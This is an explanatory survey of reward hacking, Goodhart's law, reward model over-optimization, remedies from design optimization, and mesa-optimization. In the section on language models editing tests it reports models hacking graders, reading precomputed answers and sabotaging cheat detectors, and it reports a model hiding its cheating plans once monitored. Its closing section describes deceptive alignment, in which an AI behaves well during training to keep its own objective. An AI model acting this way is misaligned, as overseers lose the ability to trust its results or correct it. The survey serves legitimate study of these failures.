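Safety researchers picked up this line of work and used it for a different purpose. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) took its formal problem from Singh and colleagues' research. It treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer had in mind:

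P(intended | written, training environment) ∝ P(written | intended, training environment) · P(intended)

If the designer tested a robot only on grass and dirt, the reward function they wrote carries no information about lava. A cautious robot can then avoid lava instead of assuming that the value its reward function assigns to it is correct.

### From anecdotes to a research problem

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which breeds programs or designs by keeping the highest-scoring ones, had many stories about specification gaming that they told at conferences but rarely published. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked the field for first-hand accounts, received 90 and published 32. They explain that researchers tended to see such results as a frustrating distraction, fix the bug and move on. They also compare evolution to a genie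 that grants wishes literally.

Several reported examples involve a system that repairs software automatically. In one, the system had to fix a sorting program, and its score depended on whether the output was in order. It made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all the other candidates.

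In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) had by then made such cases a research problem, which they called "reward hacking". In their running example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. They looked for general causes and argued against treating each case as one designer's incompetence. For instance, the robot sees only part of the office, so any reward based on what it sees can be exploited. Complicated software has bugs, and a capable agent may find them. A reward also has to be computed on physical hardware, which an agent could in principle tamper with.

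Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both misspecified fitness functions and the exploitation of software bugs, which Lehman and colleagues put in separate categories. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) single out "reward tampering", in which an AI system takes control of the mechanism that produces its reward, as particularly worrying.

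In *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues wrote that less prior work existed on wrong objective functions than on distribution shift. They cite evolved hardware, including a circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. They do not cite Randløv and Alstrøm, Ng and colleagues' 1999 paper, or Singh and colleagues. Yet at least one of them, John Schulman, knew the shaping theorem. He had devoted part of a 2015 paper on reinforcement learning to it, citing Ng and colleagues, and *Concrete Problems* cites that 2015 paper for something else. The omission looks more like a judgement about relevance than ignorance, though it made the subject seem newer to readers than it was.

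The connection became explicit a few years later. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, combined several existing collections, including that of Lehman and colleagues, into a public list called *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). The list includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely poor. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define the term as behaviour that meets "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They also restate the 1999 result that shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based.

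One of the best-known cases on the list is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the course. An agent at OpenAI learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. The same problem had occurred in the bicycle example 18 years earlier.

### Goodhart's law and incentive contracts

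Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government uses it for control. He was thinking of the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy. Amodei and colleagues give a catchier version of Goodhart's law, that a metric used as a target "ceases to be a good metric". Their wording is much closer to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version than to Goodhart's own.

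The law covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant separated in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the mildest one, the proxy is the true value plus random error. If the value and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores 4 points above average on the proxy has an expected true value only 2 points above average. Options with higher scores are still better on average. The damage is worse when optimization leads to conditions where the old relation between the proxy and the true value no longer holds. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a robot cleans more when it uses more bleach and rewards it for using bleach, which leads the robot to pour bleach down the drain.

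Steven Kerr's management paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects such cases. Kerr described orphanages whose budgets depended on how many children they housed, which gave their directors a reason to make adoption difficult. He also described universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. His explanation, that organizations are drawn to simple and visible measures, would fit most entries on Krakovna's list.

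Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary is happy to work 40 hours a week and divide them between test preparation and encouraging curiosity as the school prefers. The school can measure test scores but not curiosity. Any bonus for scores makes an hour of test preparation worth more to the teacher than an hour spent encouraging curiosity, so the teacher shifts hours to test preparation. If the school needs both, the best bonus may be zero.

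That remedy does not work for reinforcement learning agents, because it relies on the teacher's willingness to do decent work for a flat salary, and a constant reward does not favor any behavior over another. The economic and machine-learning models describe the same distortion but make different assumptions about what the agent would do without incentives.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare misspecified rewards to incomplete contracts. They point out that no contract covers every situation, but human contracts mostly work because laws, customs and shared expectations supply the missing terms. A worker told to carry a box across a room knows to avoid knocking over a vase in the way, even if nobody mentions it. They conclude that an AI system would need some way to fill in such implied terms. Bengio and colleagues similarly observe that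 people who stand to gain put substantial effort into obeying the letter of a law while defeating its spirit.

### Capability, and proxies that nobody can hack

Sorg and colleagues expected "wrong" rewards to become less useful as agents improved. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that such rewards can also become more harmful. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four simulated environments and trained agents of varying capability by changing factors such as network size and training length. The more capable agents often earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one.

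In a traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop a car on the ramp to block those behind it. Highway traffic then moved fast enough to raise the average speed, even though some cars never reached their destination. The change was sudden, so tests on the smaller networks would have given no warning. However, the researchers introduced the flaws in the rewards themselves, and the experiments don't show how often real designers make similar mistakes.

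Can a designer find a proxy that no agent can exploit? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) answered this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let J₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π and J₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₂(π′) > J₂(π) and J₁(π′) < J₁(π)

so that switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement and makes things worse. They proved that if the agent may choose any policy, including ones that act at random with chosen probabilities, then an unhackable proxy has to rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exceptions are trivial cases where one of the two rewards rates every policy the same.

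A small example shows why the condition is so strict. Each day a robot mops, dusts or idles. The true rewards for these are 3, 2 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 3, 1 and 0, so both rank the activities in the same order. A robot that dusts every day averages a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A robot that mops on half the days and idles on the others averages 1.5 on both. The proxy therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though its true reward is lower. If the robot had to choose one activity and stick to it, the proxy would be unhackable.

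Potential-based shaping, the subject of the 1999 theorem, changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount. It is therefore one of the few changes to a reward that are safe in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

Their theorem shows that a bad switch exists, but not that training will make it. In the example, a robot that maximizes the proxy mops every day, which is also the best thing it could do. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from other mathematical results on Goodhart's law. It argues that because developers cannot tell in advance when more optimization will start to do harm, there should be a principled limit on how far anyone optimizes general-purpose AI. The claim that developers cannot tell in advance is well supported. But the case for a limit depends on the gap between proxy and goal usually being harmful,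 and being unable to rule out a harmful gap is not much evidence of that.

### Language models that edit the tests

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, often rewarding them when their code passes automatic tests. *Reward Function Design* describes the obvious hack of replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. The file-deleting program in Lehman and colleagues' collection did much the same thing.

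In 2025, several groups measured how often models engage in reward hacking. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. In one attempt, it searched the running program's memory for the answer the grader had already computed, and returned that. On a larger set of software tasks, o3 hacked the scoring in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or about 0.7%. METR suspected that the gap arose partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore means little without a description of the tasks.

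*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes the need to judge what counts as a hack. It alters tests to contradict the written instructions, so a program can pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Hiding the tests from the models cut cheating to almost nothing, but it also takes away information that an honest programmer would use.

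The bicycle agent had no access to its designers' intentions beyond the reward, but a language model can often state the implied terms that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines to supply, and still act against them. When METR described o3's behaviour to the model and asked whether the user had wanted this, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. A better description of the goal may therefore not be enough.

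Penalizing visible signs of cheating can backfire. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a model that often wrote out plans to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalized such reasoning heavily, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

Researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). When the training instructions told the model that hacking was acceptable, it hacked just as much, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%.

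## Reward model over-optimization and offline model-based optimization

People wrote the reward functions for the bicycle and the racing boat by hand. Nobody can write down a rule for a good summary, so engineers train a second network to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. With enough training, the language model drifts towards answers that this "reward model" overrates. Protein engineers and materials scientists have the same problem when they fit a model to past experiments and search for the design with the highest predicted score. The two groups developed similar remedies, including one that is nearly identical in both fields, but the main papers in each field do not cite work from the other.

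### Two searches against a learned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. First, engineers train a language model to imitate example answers. Then they sample pairs of answers from it, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train the reward model on those choices. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives to the language model's answers. A simpler substitute for the last step is best-of-n selection, which samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

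Offline model-based optimization starts from a fixed table of designs and measurements, such as 21,263 superconductors and the temperatures below which they superconduct. Researchers fit a regression model to the table and look for the design with the highest predicted value. "Offline" means they can't test new designs along the way, because building a protein or a robot is slow and expensive.

A learned model can be accurate on average and still ruin such a search. If it badly overrates one design in 10,000, the errors will barely affect its score on an ordinary accuracy test, but a search through a million designs will find about a hundred of these overrated designs and rank them at the top. Because a model with good average accuracy can still make large errors near the optimum, *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) examines where a model must be accurate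 for optimization to succeed.

Staying close to the data avoids many of these errors but works against the goal of finding something better than anything in the table. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) call this conflict one of the field's core challenges. RLHF has the same conflict because the reward model learns from answers that the language model gave before tuning, and tuning is supposed to change those answers.

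### Curves that rise and fall

Measuring over-optimization with real people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during optimization.

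They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the initial model π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all possible answers x. The divergence is 0 if both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π concentrates on answers that π₀ rarely gives. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so taking the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

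Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Setting the initial model's gold score to 0, Gao and colleagues found that the score followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the damage that eventually outweighs them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero, meaning no net gain, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score generally keeps rising past the peak, so an engineer who watches only the proxy won't see the decline.

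The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several, and they say it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that tune a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

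Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy more, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The gold model is also a proxy for human preferences. One test question asked what is full of holes but still holds water. A small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest among ten answers, and an answer about a pothole highest among 30,000. The gold model gave the sponge answer 0.48 and the pothole answer 0.55, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

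### The optimizer's curse

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores would appear even without neural networks. Suppose that 100 answers have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution, and that the reward model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The proxy scores then have a variance of 2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the highest proxy score averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.5. True value and error have equal variance, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the top answer's expected true value is only about 1.8.

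Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value is overestimated. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the highest estimate averages 0.85. The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. With true values 1 apart, it averages 0.54 according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, while the original paper reported 0.22.

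Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink noisier estimates more. In the example with 100 answers, this means halving every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same answer on top because all the scores are equally noisy. When the noise is unequal, shrinking can change the choice. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, so the option with the lower original estimate is the better choice.

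The curse explains disappointment but can't by itself explain a falling gold score. In the example, as in the mildest form of Goodhart's law, a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average. The largest of n standard normal draws averages at most √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n selection. The winner's expected true value is therefore at most √(log n), and it keeps rising slowly as n grows.

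Gao and colleagues derive a more general version of the same halving rule under the name "regressional Goodhart", Manheim and Garrabrant's term for the mildest form of Goodhart's law. In this setting, regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues also conclude that any fall in the gold score must have some further cause.

### Rare, large errors

One possible cause is that the errors aren't normally distributed. Suppose the reward model also adds 20 points to one answer in 1,000, at random. The last column of the table shows the winner's true value in that case.

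| Answers sampled | Winner's proxy score, normal errors | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, with rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Selecting the answer with the highest reward model score works with 100 answers because there is usually none that the model greatly overrates. With 1,000 answers there probably is one, and it will be selected regardless of its quality.

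Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value and considered answers with proxy scores above a threshold. They proved that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the true value's, the expected true value of these answers falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so extreme optimization ends up no better than none. If the error's tail is light enough, the expected true value grows without limit, provided that true values have no upper limit.

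A KL penalty, which discourages the language model from moving away from π₀, gives no protection against heavy tails. Suppose that scores exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. A model that raises the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 200 increases its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from π₀ of only 0.04 nats. Raising the average of a standard normal score by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

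Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the original policy and raise the average reward by only about 0.026. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the theorem for light tails assumes that error and true value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice.

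Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiments mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at every length, and optimization will then produce answers so long that added length no longer improves them. The proxy's errors then depend on which answers the optimization reaches. Most of the design researchers' remedies address this kind of error.

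### Keeping the search near the data

At first, design researchers did not all agree that a search should stay near its data. In *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018), Brookes and Listgarten criticized earlier methods for relying on a prior, a probability distribution that favours designs resembling known ones, because it might restrict the search unnecessarily. A few months later, in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019), Brookes, Park and Listgarten made a prior central to their new method.

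The method fits a generative model p₀(x) to the designs that the regression model learned from. Let S be the event that a design has the desired property, such as fluorescence above some threshold. The regression model supplies P(S | x), and the aim is to sample from

p(x | S) = p₀(x) · P(S | x) / P(S)

A design needs a good predicted chance of success and a reasonable probability under the prior, p₀. Since success (S) hardly ever occurs under p₀, the algorithm begins with an easy threshold and raises it in steps, each time refitting its search distribution to the samples that meet the current threshold.

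The KL penalty in RLHF does nearly the same thing. The language model maximizes

E[r(x)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward and λ the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). If r(x) is λ log P(S | x), this is exactly the distribution that Brookes and colleagues sample from, with π₀ as the prior. For that choice of reward, the two are the same formal object.

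The choice of reward matters in practice, though. Conditioning uses the logarithm of a probability as its reward, which is never above 0, so it can't make any design more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was under the prior. Most reward models have no upper bound, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward would rule out their catastrophic case.

Three years before Gao and colleagues' paper, Brookes and colleagues tested conditioning by adaptive sampling on fluorescent proteins, using a set-up much like the gold reward model. They fitted one model to real measurements and treated its predictions as the true fluorescence, then trained separate regression models on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth. Three methods without a prior found proteins with high predicted but low true fluorescence. Conditioning by adaptive sampling reached the highest true fluorescence of the eight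 methods compared.

Gao and colleagues found less benefit from the KL penalty. In their experiments it raised the language model's proxy score at a given KL divergence but not its gold score, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this may depend on their settings. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Brookes and colleagues let each method use up a fixed budget of samples, which favours a method that limits how far it moves from its starting point, while Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal KL divergence from the initial model.

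KL divergence is also a crude measure of danger. A language model that switches from British to American spelling may move far from π₀ without its answers getting better or worse, while a targeted change that adds very few nats of divergence can do a lot of harm.

### Correcting the learned model

Engineers can also leave the search alone and make the learned model more accurate wherever the search goes. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020), in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*, retrain the regression model at every step without collecting any new data. Each old data point gets the weight

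w(x) = p_θ(x) / p₀(x)

where p_θ is the current search distribution, so that known designs resembling the current candidates count for more. The cost is that the model then depends on fewer points. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², and for four designs with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 0 it is 144/102, or about 1.4. Fannjiang and Listgarten therefore recommend combining autofocusing with a method that keeps the search near the data.

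Another test used superconductors, again with a fitted model as the ground truth, and with training data drawn to resemble the lower 80% of the materials. For designs produced by conditioning by adaptive sampling, autofocusing raised the median critical temperature from 51.5 to 76.4 kelvin and the share that beat everything in the training data from 0.11% to 3.78%.

RLHF engineers more often collect new labels, which they can do because asking people to compare two answers costs much less than making a new material. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score, though they expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimization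 shrank from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to autofocusing, because it corrects the reward model for the language model's changing answers without new labels.

Another family of remedies comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent only on recorded experience. Such an agent may overestimate an action that nobody in the recordings tried, and it never gets to try the action and find out. Researchers responded with pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions that the data say little about. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, applied this idea to design. They start from known designs and change them step by step to raise the model's prediction,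 which tends to produce inputs that the model overrates. They then train the model f to minimize

½ E_data[(f(x) − y)²] + c · (E_found[f(x)] − E_data[f(x)])

The first term fits the predictions to the measurements y. The second lowers the predictions for inputs the search found and raises them for the known designs. If c is too large, the search never moves away from the known designs.

A KL penalty discourages every unusual answer, including those the reward model scores correctly. Conservative training instead lowers predictions where a search is likely to end up. A third method uses an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Disagreement among the models suggests that their predictions are unreliable, so engineers can optimize the lowest prediction, or the average minus some multiple of the spread. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline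 Black-Box Optimization* (2026) notes that design researchers seldom use the spread, because their usual networks give a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues compared ensembles with conservative models. Averaged over seven tasks on a normalized scale, a single ordinary model scored 0.75, ensembles scored 0.83 when using the lowest prediction and 0.85 when using the average prediction, and the conservative model scored 0.985. The ensembles did slightly better on a DNA task, but their designs for the body of a four-legged robot were worse than the best one already in the dataset.

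Ensembles are also a common remedy in RLHF, but one paper's title says they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". This is probably because disagreement between members reveals only the errors they don't share. If all the reward models learned to favor longer answers from the same comparisons, they will all give a long, bad answer a high score.

### What counts as the truth

Design researchers have some benchmark tasks with known true scores, which are hard to get for language models. In one of Design-Bench's eight tasks, researchers can look up the true score of any design because laboratories had measured how strongly a particular protein binds to every possible eight-letter DNA sequence. The robot tasks score designs with a simulator. The superconductor and drug-molecule tasks use a fitted model as the ground truth, which has the same weakness as the gold reward model.

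The word "oracle" has two meanings in this literature. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues use it for the true scoring function, while Brookes and colleagues and Fannjiang and Listgarten use it for the learned model, which may be wrong. A reader who assumes the wrong meaning will misunderstand a phrase like "optimizing the oracle".

The gap between prediction and truth also has several names. Smith and Winkler's "expected disappointment" is the same quantity as the "hacking gap" in *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), a paper on choosing language-model answers while protecting the privacy of people who supplied the preferences. Fannjiang and Listgarten's "oracle gap" differs slightly because it averages absolute errors, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel as they can in the other two measures.

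### Who cited whom

Gao and colleagues cite neither the design papers nor Smith and Winkler. They discuss Goodhart's law, specification gaming, overfitting and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a network fail. The papers on the three design methods appeared before Gao and colleagues' paper, so they could not have cited it. They could have cited earlier safety work on reward hacking, but they discuss Bayesian optimization, offline reinforcement learning and adversarial examples instead.

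The two literatures share a source, since Gao et al. and Brookes et al. both cite the paper by Szegedy et al. that made adversarial examples famous. Engineers were using KL penalties to tune language models by 2020, about a year after conditioning by adaptive sampling appeared. This looks more like parallel development from a common starting point than one side rediscovering the other's work.

Since 2025 the literatures have begun to connect, often by way of Skalse and colleagues' paper on reward hacking or through offline reinforcement learning:

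- *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the design field, takes "reward hacking" from Skalse and colleagues and calls it "objective hacking". This is renaming with a citation.
- *RosettaSearch* (2026) cites the same paper for a problem in protein design. Language models that were supposed to raise a confidence score for protein structures repeated short motifs, added long runs of one amino acid, or returned the natural protein unchanged.
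- *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites a tutorial on offline reinforcement learning alongside the research on reward models.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Gao and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues, and economists' work on the "winner's curse", the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated the prize.
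- *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the design field's word "surrogate" for a learned reward, and reviews over-optimization, ensembles and offline reinforcement learning together.

The optimizer's curse could have connected the two fields much earlier. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig described it in the 2009 edition of their widely used AI textbook. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a 2011 post on the safety community's forum LessWrong, quoted their passage and cited Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse*. The idea is older than that paper, which cites a 1971 paper on bidding in high-risk situations and a 1974 note on biased revenue estimates for investment projects.

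Statisticians also missed each other's work. Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that he and two colleagues published much the same idea in 2007, a year after Smith and Winkler and independently of them. Other researchers have cited the 2007 paper three times, which he blames partly on its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

Citations to an idea don't guarantee that people apply it, even in the journal where it first appeared. Smith and Winkler published their warning in *Management Science*. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the past decade of that journal. All but two estimated the benefits of a decision rule with a method that the winner's curse makes too optimistic.

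## Mesa-optimization and learned optimization

When engineers tune a language model against a reward model, the search for high scores happens during training. A trained network may also search or learn each time it runs, without any change to its parameters. Mainstream researchers have built such networks on purpose since about 1990, and call the approach "meta-learning" or "learning to learn". In 2019 AI safety researchers coined the term "mesa-optimization" for cases where training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, possibly without anyone intending it. They worried that the network might optimize for the wrong objective.

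### Learning to learn

Meta-learning nests one learning process inside another. The outer process, usually ordinary training, slowly changes the network's weights over many related tasks, while the inner process adapts quickly to each new task. In the work closest to mesa-optimization, the inner process leaves the weights unchanged and relies on a recurrent network, which can store information about the current task in the activations it passes from one step to the next.

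Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis was subtitled "On Learning how to Learn: The Meta-Meta-Meta...-Hook". In 1992 and 1993 he published papers on networks that can modify their own weights. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) calls such networks perhaps the most general approach to meta-learning, but adds that their learning rules are very difficult to train.

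*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes a simpler arrangement that Hochreiter and colleagues used in 2001. At each step, a recurrent network receives an input x and the correct y for the previous step, and has to output the y that matches x. Every episode uses a different function from the same family, such as straight lines with different slopes. Over many episodes, the network gets better at working out the current function from the answers it has received so far. It can still do this after the researchers freeze its weights, so the learning within an episode must happen in its activations.

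Andrychowicz and colleagues applied the idea to training itself. Gradient descent improves a network by repeatedly moving its parameters θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss f fastest, which the gradient ∇f gives. They replaced this fixed rule with a small recurrent network g that has parameters φ of its own:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + gₜ(∇f(θₜ), φ)

The outer training adjusted φ to keep the loss f low at every step, on average over many problems. After training on a digit classifier with 20 hidden units, the learned optimizer reduced the loss faster than standard hand-designed methods. It also worked on classifiers with 40 hidden units or a second hidden layer, but failed on one with a different activation function.

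In November 2016, Duan, Schulman and colleagues, in *RL²*, and Wang's group at DeepMind each brought meta-learning to reinforcement learning. Both groups trained a recurrent network with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and gave it its last action and the resulting reward as extra inputs.

A simple test is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. It has to try several machines to find a good one, but bad machines pay out less often. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, the network that Duan and colleagues trained won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for a closely related problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times on average and the Gittins index won 463.7. A network of the same design did as well as the Gittins index when the researchers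 trained it to imitate that method, so the shortfall came from the outer training.

RL² networks learn to explore without being given an exploration strategy. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the outer objective counts reward over several episodes of the same task, so learning about the task early leads to more reward in later episodes.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 pairs of slot machines, with 100 pulls per pair, and then froze the weights. On new pairs, the network did better than two standard bandit algorithms but worse than the Gittins index. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance. They stress that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the network, and they consider this an advantage because the procedure can exploit regularities in the tasks.

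### An optimizer with its own objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) present the same possibility as more worrying in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the search that produced this result.

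Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and the quantity it optimizes the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and its own objective is the mesa-objective. They write the relation between the two as

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The network with parameters θ finds the policy π_θ that is best by its mesa-objective. Training then picks the θ whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects training only through the policy, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour on the training tasks.

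This gives two separate alignment problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and reward misspecification is a failure of it. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. Suppose that an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for doors or to search for red things. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent would skilfully go to the wrong place. (An agent can also do this without any inner search, since goal misgeneralization requires none.)

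Why would training produce an optimizer at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. An environment has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Training has a budget P of "optimization power", measured in bits. Building a network that can do x bits of searching when it runs uses up f(x) of the budget, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

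(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the network should do 5 bits of search, and training supplies the other 97.5 bits for each situation. With 40 kinds, the network should do 20 bits, and training supplies only 15 for each. So more varied environments favour networks that search for themselves. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model rests on many questionable assumptions.

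"Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. A mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective behaves well in training so that training won't change that objective. In the paper's example, a robot runs through the same small grid five times, and only the first two runs are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three.

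For this to happen, the robot's objective must extend beyond the next change to its parameters. The robot must also have some idea of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. Looking for the right moment to defect also takes computation that an honest robot could use for the task. Hubinger and colleagues call their work speculative and say that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

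### What the safety paper took from meta-learning

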